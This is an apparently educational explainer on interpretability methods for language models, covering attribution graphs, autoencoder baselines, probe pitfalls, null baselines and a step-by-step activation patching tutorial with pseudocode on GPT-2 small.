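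The model needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs of digits, such as the "_6 + _9" feature, because a feature can't detect a sum in one step. Without that step, a feature's input before the threshold is a contribution from one number plus a contribution from the other. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both sums that equal 5, that total is positive, so at least one of the other two inputs must be positive as well, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

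To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its normal activation in the original model and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer. They kept the attention weights frozen.

| Group suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers ending in 6 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| Numbers ending in 9 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 91 |
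| Approximate size of either number | Size path suppressed, last-digit path intact |
| "_6 + _9" | Probability spread over a range of about five answers |

The separation between the paths is good evidence for the graph, but the answers are harder to interpret. The answer of 98 would result if the model kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model produced 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

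The interventions were also a fairly lenient test. In most of their case studies, the researchers changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. This can show that a group matters roughly as predicted, but the graph makes much more detailed predictions about individual features and layers. In a broader test on pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers.

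### Where the graphs fail

The most serious gap in attribution graphs arises because they hold attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it can't show why the model attended to that token, which is the main thing an induction head computes. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

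Error nodes can also hide the computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capital letters, nearly all the nodes on those tokens were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graph also shows only active features, so it can leave out inactive ones that matter to the explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and known names suppress them. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires noticing that these features are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

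According to third-party notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of the prompts they tried. This estimate is a judgement, not a measured success rate, but it is a useful warning for anyone who has seen only the published examples. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose cases in which attention wasn't central.

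Two months after the original papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for producing these graphs on open models, with a viewer hosted by Neuronpedia. According to the library's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, users can also set features to any value and see how the output changes, so outsiders can run the same kind of check as in the addition example. The basic library still uses transcoders only for the MLPs, so it doesn't solve the problem with attention. Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining each attention score by pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it, but the number of pairs grows very quickly.

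### Features from random networks

If interpretable features reveal what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should have few of them. Heap and colleagues tested this on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights, had a Llama model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels.

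In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. This seems to be because a token starts with the same vector every time, even in a random network, so it remains recognisable in later layers. An autoencoder can then learn an easily labelled feature for that token. In a control where every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, label scores fell almost to chance.

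The trained and random models still had different features. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models, such as the "Stark" feature, stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had accurately labeled features that responded to many different tokens.

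The result also depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear gap. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43%.

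They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. When each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training. These directions still had plenty of room to learn, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, which is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular.

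Autoencoders with completely fixed decoder directions did worse on most measures. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal training and 79% for the looser restriction. Their encoders could still learn which texts should activate each feature. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions instead, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method, which seems right given these gaps.

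Their editing test matters most to anyone who relies on steering. The goal was, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Normal autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and those with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The test trains a mask to choose which features to change, and with tens of thousands of directions available, some combination will often work. Steering is a harder test of a label when the researcher picks the feature and predicts the change before seeing any results.

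## Why a convincing picture can be wrong

An explanation based on an attention map, a lens readout or a feature label may be wrong because the researcher settled on it too early, or because the pattern came from chance or from how they set up the analysis. The pattern can also be real but show information that the model doesn't use.

### The person looking at the picture

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two widely used tools help data scientists notice faults in a model. Both tools chart how much each input, such as a person's age, contributes to a prediction. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they often meet, then planted such problems in US census data from 1994 and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven participants used one of the tools to explore the data and a model, and answered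 questions about them.

| Planted problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of the high earners changed to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The false ages made the model's predictions jump at 38. The researchers asked specifically about age and income, but seven people still missed the problem. Participants did better when the question pointed to the difficulty. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work on current data.

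The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could correctly describe what the charts showed, even though they had a tutorial. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it or the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced participants did this less.

All eleven people in the first study had a tool, so it can't show whether they would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners, some of whom had no tool. Compared with that group, people with static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think more carefully, didn't help either, and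 participants found them more tiring to use.

They think this happens because people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Suppose a user has to change one passenger's details so that the prediction switches from survival to death. Raising the passenger's age from 37 to 70 seems right, because older passengers were less likely to survive. But this passenger travelled in first class, so the model still predicts survival. In exploratory analyses, experience with machine learning didn't protect people from such mistakes, which conflicts with the hint from 2020. Scepticism and low confidence tended to go with more accurate answers.

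Both studies used models of tabular data, so the figures may not apply to specialists looking at a language model, but the habit of stopping at a plausible answer probably does. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a theme in the top sentences for most random directions, and someone who sees "spider" in a lens readout can come up with a plausible explanation just as easily. Looking at more layers may add detail to that explanation without testing it.

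### Patterns where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 50 of every 1,000 tests give a positive result by chance when there is no real effect.

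*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about films. Some of the main directions in the model's activations still correlate with whether the review is positive, at p < 0.05. These correlations are weak, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them.

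A harder problem comes from probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. Probes beat guessing even on networks with random weights, because the activations still differ from token to token. A probe can therefore learn to tell reviews containing "awful" from those containing "wonderful". This effect is real, so correcting for multiple tests doesn't stop researchers from wrongly crediting it to something the model learned.

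The paper therefore recommends comparing each result with a null baseline, which is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find. For example, a researcher might randomise the model's weights B times, train a probe on each random version, and count how many of these probes do at least as well as the one on the real model:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random versions match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

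The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random versions each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain this information, since the test measures what training added and much of the information is already available from the token embeddings.

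The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Its baseline kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than that, so they do add something, but a researcher who compared them only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

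A baseline has to match the question. Shuffling the labels, another common baseline, tests whether a probe can succeed by fitting noise. A probe on random BERT could pass that test for sentiment, because the words in a review do predict its label. The tests of saliency maps and autoencoders also used random networks as a baseline.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not require statistical tests for exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. A researcher can browse lens readouts without computing a p-value, but needs a baseline before reporting one as a finding.

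### Choices that change the result

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to study when a concept becomes visible inside Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contained a passage and a table that matched languages to symbols, such as "Japanese → K". One instruction asked for the symbol of the passage's language. A control instruction asked only whether the passage contained a question mark, so the model didn't need to identify the language. The language's name ranked higher in the readout when the model had to identify the language, by an average of 0.0891 on a scale from 0 (bottom of the vocabulary) to 1 (top).

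The control prompt includes the table so that both prompts contain the word "Japanese". The table has no other purpose there, so it would have been natural to leave it out, but some of the difference in the readout would then have come from that word. When Mazaheri deliberately built a control without the table, the gain rose 26%, to 0.1126. The extra effect was in the predicted direction, so nothing about the result would have looked wrong.

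The choice of measure mattered too. On the scale from 0 to 1, ranks 1 and 25 differ by only about 0.0001, because the vocabulary has 248,320 tokens. A logarithmic measure separates them clearly. The effect of the task peaked at layer 26 on the 0-to-1 scale and at layer 41 on the logarithmic one, so someone who computed both could have reported whichever peak fitted their theory.

Activation patching results can also depend on chance, through which prompt supplies activations to which other prompt. In a task about tracking objects, Mazaheri patched 42 components using four random pairings of the same prompts. After correction for multiple tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components had significant effects, but only 14 had significant effects in all four pairings. Most of the unstable results came from single attention heads with small effects, so a small effect from one head under one pairing is weak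 evidence.

### Information the model doesn't use

Mazaheri also trained a probe to identify the language of the passage. It was right 57.5% of the time on the prompts about question marks, compared with 9% for the same procedure with shuffled labels. The model encoded the language even though this task didn't require it, perhaps because knowing the language is useful for reading almost any text.

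To test how well a readout reflects what the model uses, Mazaheri patched in layer 39 activations from a prompt whose passage was in a different language. If the model used the new language, it would look up that language in the original prompt's table and give a specific wrong answer. In separate runs, Mazaheri patched the whole residual stream, the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and the output of one head.

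The three interventions raised the new language in the J-lens readout by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 on the logarithmic measure), enough to move a word from rank 1,000 to between about 15 and 23. Their effects on the answer differed much more. Patching the residual stream raised the score of the predicted wrong answer, relative to the other wrong options, by 2.56, while the other two interventions raised it by only 0.44 and 0.35. The model switched to the predicted answer in 29 of 80 cases with the residual stream, 1 with all the attention heads and 0 with the single head.

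The residual stream contains what the heads wrote and much else, so it isn't surprising that it had the largest effect. But a researcher who saw only the readouts would have had no reason to expect this. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, but it shows that the size of a J-lens shift can't be taken as a measure of influence on the answer. The lens still detected something relevant, because when Mazaheri removed the lens direction for the new language from the patched stream at layer 39, the predicted wrong answer became noticeably less common. Removing random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

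In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for the same gap in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. By step 1,000, the first of these points, a probe could already read the variable that each task depended on. Given one example of each class, it ranked them correctly at least 99% of the time. At that step, the largest model's own outputs were barely better than chance at the same distinction.

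Xun then added the probe's direction to the model's activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the probe's direction did no better or worse than the random ones. It made the answer worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. About two of 48 tests would show such a difference by chance, and Xun accepts that the single improvement may be noise.

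These results are good evidence that a direction that works for reading a variable may not work for steering, but they don't show that the models ignored the variable. The intervention was the simplest one available, adding one direction at one place. In the two largest models, the test's noise level was higher than the largest effect measured anywhere in the study, so the test could have missed small effects. A replication on two OLMo-2 models pointed the same way but counted only as "weak" under rules Xun had fixed in advance. The nearly perfect probes at step 1,000 also raise the dead-salmon question, because a probe that works so early may be detecting differences between the prompts themselves. A comparison with an untrained network would help settle this.

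A model can also use the information for something other than what the researcher assumes. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer. Just before such a model writes the name of a possible answer, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. A probe trained to predict the final answer from activations during the reasoning could pick this up whether or not the model has chosen that answer. Researchers may therefore be wrong when they conclude from the probe's success that the model has already decided.

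To separate the upcoming candidate from the final answer, the researchers looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, before it had mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was about 23%), and the answer probe 22.1% (chance was about 19%). Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. To check that the answer probe could detect an answer signal, the researchers added an artificial one to the activations. The probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength, although a natural signal might take a different form.

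They found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, using multiple-choice exam questions and a probe that had access to all of the reasoning so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, the task and the probe all differed from the first experiment, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. A probe for the final answer may therefore be detecting the answer, the next word or both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a second probe at the same position.

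Han and colleagues also tried to test whether the signal they had read affects the answer. They planned to steer the model along the probe's direction, but first they checked that steering worked at all. They steered the model towards a different candidate at the point where it writes its answer, which should have changed some answers but changed none of 400. Under a rule they had set in advance, this made the steering experiment uninterpretable. Without the check, they might have reported that the signal has no effect on the model, when the steering itself may have been ineffective.

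A later, exploratory experiment replaced the whole activation at layer 20 before the mention of one candidate with the activation from before the mention of another. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This fits the idea that the activation mainly controlled the next word, but the experiment had no preset threshold below which a change in the final answer would count as none.

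### Three kinds of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many such errors come from making a stronger kind of claim than the evidence allows. They distinguish three kinds, and use the example of a chat model that refuses harmful requests:

- An association claim is that activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. A successful probe supports this, but it doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal.
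- An intervention claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. An experiment supports this for the prompts and changes that the researchers tried. It doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request.
- A counterfactual claim concerns one particular case. For example, on a prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, a certain change would have made it refuse.

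If an automatically generated label predicts when a feature is active, that is evidence only of an association. If removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that supports a claim about the effect of removing it. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims, about what would have happened if something had been different, very hard to verify. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see the effect of that exact change. But people usually want to know, for example, what would have happened if the model had not recognised a request as harmful, and it is difficult to change that and nothing else.

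### Turning a picture into a testable claim

Take the head in GPT-2 small that attends mostly to "Mary" at position 14 of the sentence about Mary and John, and the claim that it copies the name. Before testing this claim, a researcher should do four things:

1. Decide whether the claim is about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual.
2. Write down a rival explanation and a result that would separate the two.
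3. Choose the measure and the null baseline.
4. Set aside prompts that played no part in forming the claim.

If the claim that the head copies names describes an association, it means that a name tends to get a higher logit when the head attends to it more. As a counterfactual, the claim means that GPT-2 would not have chosen "Mary" in this sentence without this head. That may be false even if the head does copy names, because other heads may copy them too. "Copies" is best understood as a claim about an intervention, meaning that the model's preference would shift towards a different name if the head's output came from that name.

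One rival explanation is that the head lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Two of the heads that Wang and colleagues studied do this. Another is that the head passes on only the name's position in the sentence, and later components look up the name itself. All three explanations fit the attention map. To tell them apart, the researcher can run the model on the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary", then patch the head's output at position 14 from that run into the run on the original sentence.

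| Explanation | Logit of "Anna" minus logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| The head copies the name | Rises |
| The head suppresses the name | Falls |
| The head passes on only the name's position | Stays about the same |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of why an experiment has to distinguish between rival explanations. A network copies a yes-or-no input into two units, A and B, and outputs "yes" if either is on. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still always right, so A alone looks like a complete explanation. By the same test, so does B alone. The researcher can show that both units matter by switching each one on separately when the input is "no". Either change makes the output "yes", which couldn't happen if the other unit were the whole explanation.

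For the Mary claim, the measure is the logit difference in the table, averaged over many pairs of sentences. For the null baseline, the researcher can patch the same head between sentences with the same names but different objects, such as "gave a drink to" and "gave a book to". The names don't differ, so any change in the logit difference shows how much the measure changes for other reasons. Randomising GPT-2's weights would be a poor baseline, because a random network has no reliable preference for the right name and beating it would prove very little.

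If the researcher tests all 144 heads and none of them copies names, about seven will still pass at p < 0.05. A head chosen for having the largest effect therefore needs a second test on new sentences, which should include new names, both name orders and some new templates. Mazaheri used 25 sets of prompts to choose the layer and the head for the experiments above. On 55 other sets, patching the residual stream at that layer had nearly the same effect on the model's answers (0.36 compared with 0.40), so the result didn't depend on the prompts used to choose the layer.

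The failed steering test is a reason to check the code before patching the head. The researcher can patch the whole residual stream at position 14 after the last layer, which must reproduce the prediction from the sentence about Anna because the logits depend on nothing else. If it doesn't, the code has a bug, and a null result for the head would be meaningless.

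## How to run an activation patching experiment

To patch an activation, a researcher copies it from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. The main difficulty is choosing the prompts and how to measure the change, because different choices can make different components look important.

### The procedure on the Mary sentence

The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study. Here it is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt is a matched version that doesn't produce that behaviour. In this example, it changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

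Both prompts must split into the same number of tokens, because the researcher copies values between matching positions. These two have fourteen tokens each and differ only at position 10. If the new name took two tokens, every later token would shift by one, and a patch at position 12 would insert a value from a different word. Printing the tokens is the safest check. Some libraries add a start-of-text token, which raises every position number by one.

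The prompts also determine what the experiment can find. Both of these prompts call for a name, so the pair isolates how the model picks between the two names, not how it comes to expect a name at all. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda works through a nearly identical pair and points out that this is deliberate.

Next, the researcher runs both prompts unchanged to check that the model can do the task. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be clearly positive for the clean prompt and clearly negative for the corrupted one. If the model gets either prompt wrong, there is no behaviour to trace, and the researcher should drop the pair. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested variants of the method on arithmetic in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, they kept only the problems that the model answered correctly.

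During the clean run, the software stores the activations. The researcher then chooses a site, which is a component at a particular layer and position. Patching the residual stream at the start of each layer takes 12 × 14 = 168 runs for this sentence, one for each combination of layer and position. Patching each head's output at all positions at once takes 144 runs, and patching each head at each position separately takes 2,016. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream, then moving to smaller ones.

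For each site, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again and overwrites the activation at that site with the stored clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual, using the new value. The researcher then calculates the normalised effect from the three scores:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and +1.4 in the patched run. The effect is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.9 / 7 = 0.7, so the patch restored 70% of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The effect can also be above 1 or below 0. A negative effect means the clean activation moved the model further from the clean answer.

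The last two steps are to sweep over all the sites and repeat the sweep on many prompts. In Nanda's sweep of the residual stream, patching in the early layers had an effect at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token without passing through the tokens in between. Most papers number GPT-2's layers from 0 to 11, so layer 7 is the eighth. The sweep shows where the model keeps the information about which name came second, but not how it uses that information.

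One pair of prompts is too few because the model's output can be biased toward one of the names. Nanda found that a fixed term in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the prompt, while the total logit difference was only about 3. Running each pair twice, with each prompt serving once as the clean one, cancels this bias. It is safer to average the clean, corrupted and patched scores over all pairs and then divide once than to divide for each pair separately. If a pair's clean and corrupted scores are close together, dividing by their difference can produce a huge effect that dominates the average.

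### Denoising and noising

The procedure above is denoising, in which the researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for sites that bring the behaviour back. In noising, the researcher patches corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for sites that break it. The code is the same with the two prompts exchanged, but the effect is now the share of the behaviour that the patch removed:

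effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

In the example, if noising a head lowers the score from +3.5 to +2.1, the effect is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2. The same head can have a large effect in one direction and none in the other, because denoising tests whether a site is enough to restore the behaviour and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A report of patching results should therefore state the direction.

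Ablation replaces an activation with a constant, such as zero or an average over many texts. It removes everything the component contributes, including information that the two prompts share, while patching changes only what differs between them. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations.

### Pseudocode and checks for bugs

This is the whole denoising experiment for one pair of prompts:

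```
clean     = tokenize("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to")
corrupted = tokenize("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to")
check that length(clean) == length(corrupted)

function score(logits):
    return logits[last position][" Mary"] - logits[last position][" John"]

clean_logits, stored = run(clean, store all activations)
corrupted_logits     = run(corrupted)
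high = score(clean_logits)
low  = score(corrupted_logits)
check that high > 0 and low < 0

for each site in sites:
    patched_logits = run(corrupted, overwrite site with stored[site])
    effect[site]   = (score(patched_logits) - low) / (high - low)
```

Bugs in this kind of code rarely cause an error message. A patch at the wrong position still produces a number, and the resulting heatmap may look reasonable. Fortunately, a researcher can work out the right answer for some patches in advance:

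- Patching a run with its own activations must leave the output unchanged, apart from tiny rounding errors. If the output changes, the code is storing and replacing different things.
- Patching the residual stream at any position before 10 must have an effect of 0, because the prompts are identical up to that point.
- Before the first layer, patching position 10 must have an effect of 1, because this is the only place where the prompts differ. Patching position 14 there must have an effect of 0.
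- After the last layer, these two results must be reversed.
- Patching the residual stream at all positions after any one layer must have an effect of 1.
- Running the corrupted prompt again after the sweep must give the original score. If it doesn't, a patch from an earlier run is still active.

Checks at both ends of the network catch opposite mistakes. Code that never applies the patch would pass the first and second checks but fail the third.

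### Swapped words or random noise

Researchers can corrupt a prompt by changing a word, such as "John" to "Mary", or by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. The second method needs no matching prompt, and Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the two methods lead to the same conclusions.

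For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but this peak was barely visible when they swapped subjects. Across the settings they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise. They found the reverse for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where effects were up to 4 times more concentrated when they swapped the numbers. A researcher therefore can't correct for the choice between noise and swapping by assuming that noise always exaggerates the effects.

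They also tried both methods on 500 sentences like the one about Mary and John. They corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name and patched the output of each head at all positions. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the table, 9.9 means layer 9, head 9, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
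|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All of these heads belong to the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described, but head 0.10 is in the wrong column. It normally attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, which should help. With noise on the second "John", most of this attention disappeared. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly.

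Noise also disturbed later heads. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name to the output attended to it with an average weight of 0.58. After a swap, they worked normally and attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that steer this attention. This fully recovered the logit difference with swapped names (an effect of 1.04), but only about half of it with noise (0.49). They think noise puts the model into a state that never occurred in training, so its normal mechanisms stop working, though they call their evidence tentative. They recommend swapping tokens wherever possible and using noise when no replacement of the right length exists. Noise can still be useful as a second check, since it found head 3.0, which swapping missed.

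### Which token to change

More seriously, all four versions of the experiment in the table missed two of the three main heads that copy the name, which Wang and colleagues identified as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

Zhang and Nanda instead replaced both names in the first clause with unrelated ones and kept the second "John". They then found all three copying heads using the logit difference. They also found the two heads that push against the answer, 10.7 and 11.10, but missed the heads that steer attention, which they had found with the first version.

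They explain that the two changes trace different information. Exchanging the roles of Mary and John changes which of the two earlier names is correct, while replacing the names changes what the model has to copy. The earlier proposal to patch between "Mary" and "Anna" replaces a name, so it suits a claim about copying. A researcher without a definite claim yet should try several corrupted prompts, since any one of them can miss an important component.

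### How probability can miss a head that hurts

Head 11.10 lowers the logit of the right name, but the second row of the table doesn't include it. That row differs from the first only in the measure.

In the corrupted runs with swapped names, the original correct answer had an average probability of only 0.03. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so patching a head could have an effect no lower than −0.03. The detection cutoff was about −0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and missed the cutoff.

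With noise, the right answer kept a probability of 0.13, which left more room for a harmful head to lower it. When the researchers replaced all the names with random ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and neither harmful head showed up in the probability. Both still showed up in the logit difference, because a logit can always go lower.

Probability also distorts positive effects. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a head always adds 1 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −3.5, the probability of the right token rises from about 0.03 to 0.08. If it starts at −0.5, the probability rises from about 0.38 to 0.62. Measured by probability, the head looks about five times as important in the second case, even though it adds the same amount to the logit difference in both.

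The choice of metric can change where an effect seems to be located. In the factual recall experiment with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. The claim that the model looks up the fact at the last token would seem much stronger with probability as the metric.

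Dividing by a probability can be even worse. One measure from earlier work on arithmetic divides the change by the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny, so dividing by it magnifies every difference between layers. Zhang and Nanda found that this was the main reason the measure gave an extremely sharp peak with swapped numbers.

They recommend the logit difference, which also ignores components that raise both names equally. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted model strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this. They also advise computing several measures for every experiment, since this takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. A yes-or-no measure, such as whether the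 top answer is right, is a poor choice for a sweep because a head that moves the model halfway to the right answer scores zero, while a small change that happens to flip the answer may get a full score.

### One layer or several at once

The factual recall results above came from patching five MLP layers together, a method called sliding window patching. The researcher patches layers 0 to 4, then layers 1 to 5, and so on. This gives clearer results when single layers have small effects, but those results can be misleading.

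Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching each window of layers together with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. The two should be about equal if the layers contribute independently. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, as Meng and colleagues had done, the highest effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. The effect of patching a single layer peaked at layer 15 and was fairly weak even there.

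They suggest two possible reasons. Several layers may together do something that none does alone, or patching a window may stop corrupted information from entering through the layers in between. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole, not to the layer at its centre. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are too small to see.

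Their experiments covered models with up to 6 billion parameters and used only denoising, so the numbers may not carry over to current models. But the arithmetic behind the argument about probability doesn't depend on the model.

### Attribution patching

A full sweep needs one run of the model per site, which soon becomes impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion sites at the level of single neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once by using gradients. With a for the activation at some site and M for the measure:

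estimated change in M = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

For denoising, the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Suppose an activation has two entries, the clean values minus the corrupted values are (0.5, −1), and the gradient is (2, 0.3). The estimated change in the score is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Dividing this by the difference between the clean and corrupted scores gives an estimate of the normalised effect. The calculation is gradient times input, with the difference between the two activations as the input.

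Attribution patching takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts to collect the activations, and one backward pass to calculate all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda compares this with exact patching in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, roughly 30,000 times as much compute.

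*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applies the same estimate to connections between components, which are even more numerous than the components.

The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Nanda found this reasonable for small pieces such as the output of one head, but poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. He presents the method as a way to find candidates, which the researcher should then patch exactly. Underestimates are therefore a bigger problem than overestimates, which the exact patch will expose, because a researcher may never test a component that appears to do nothing.

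### Saturation and cancellation

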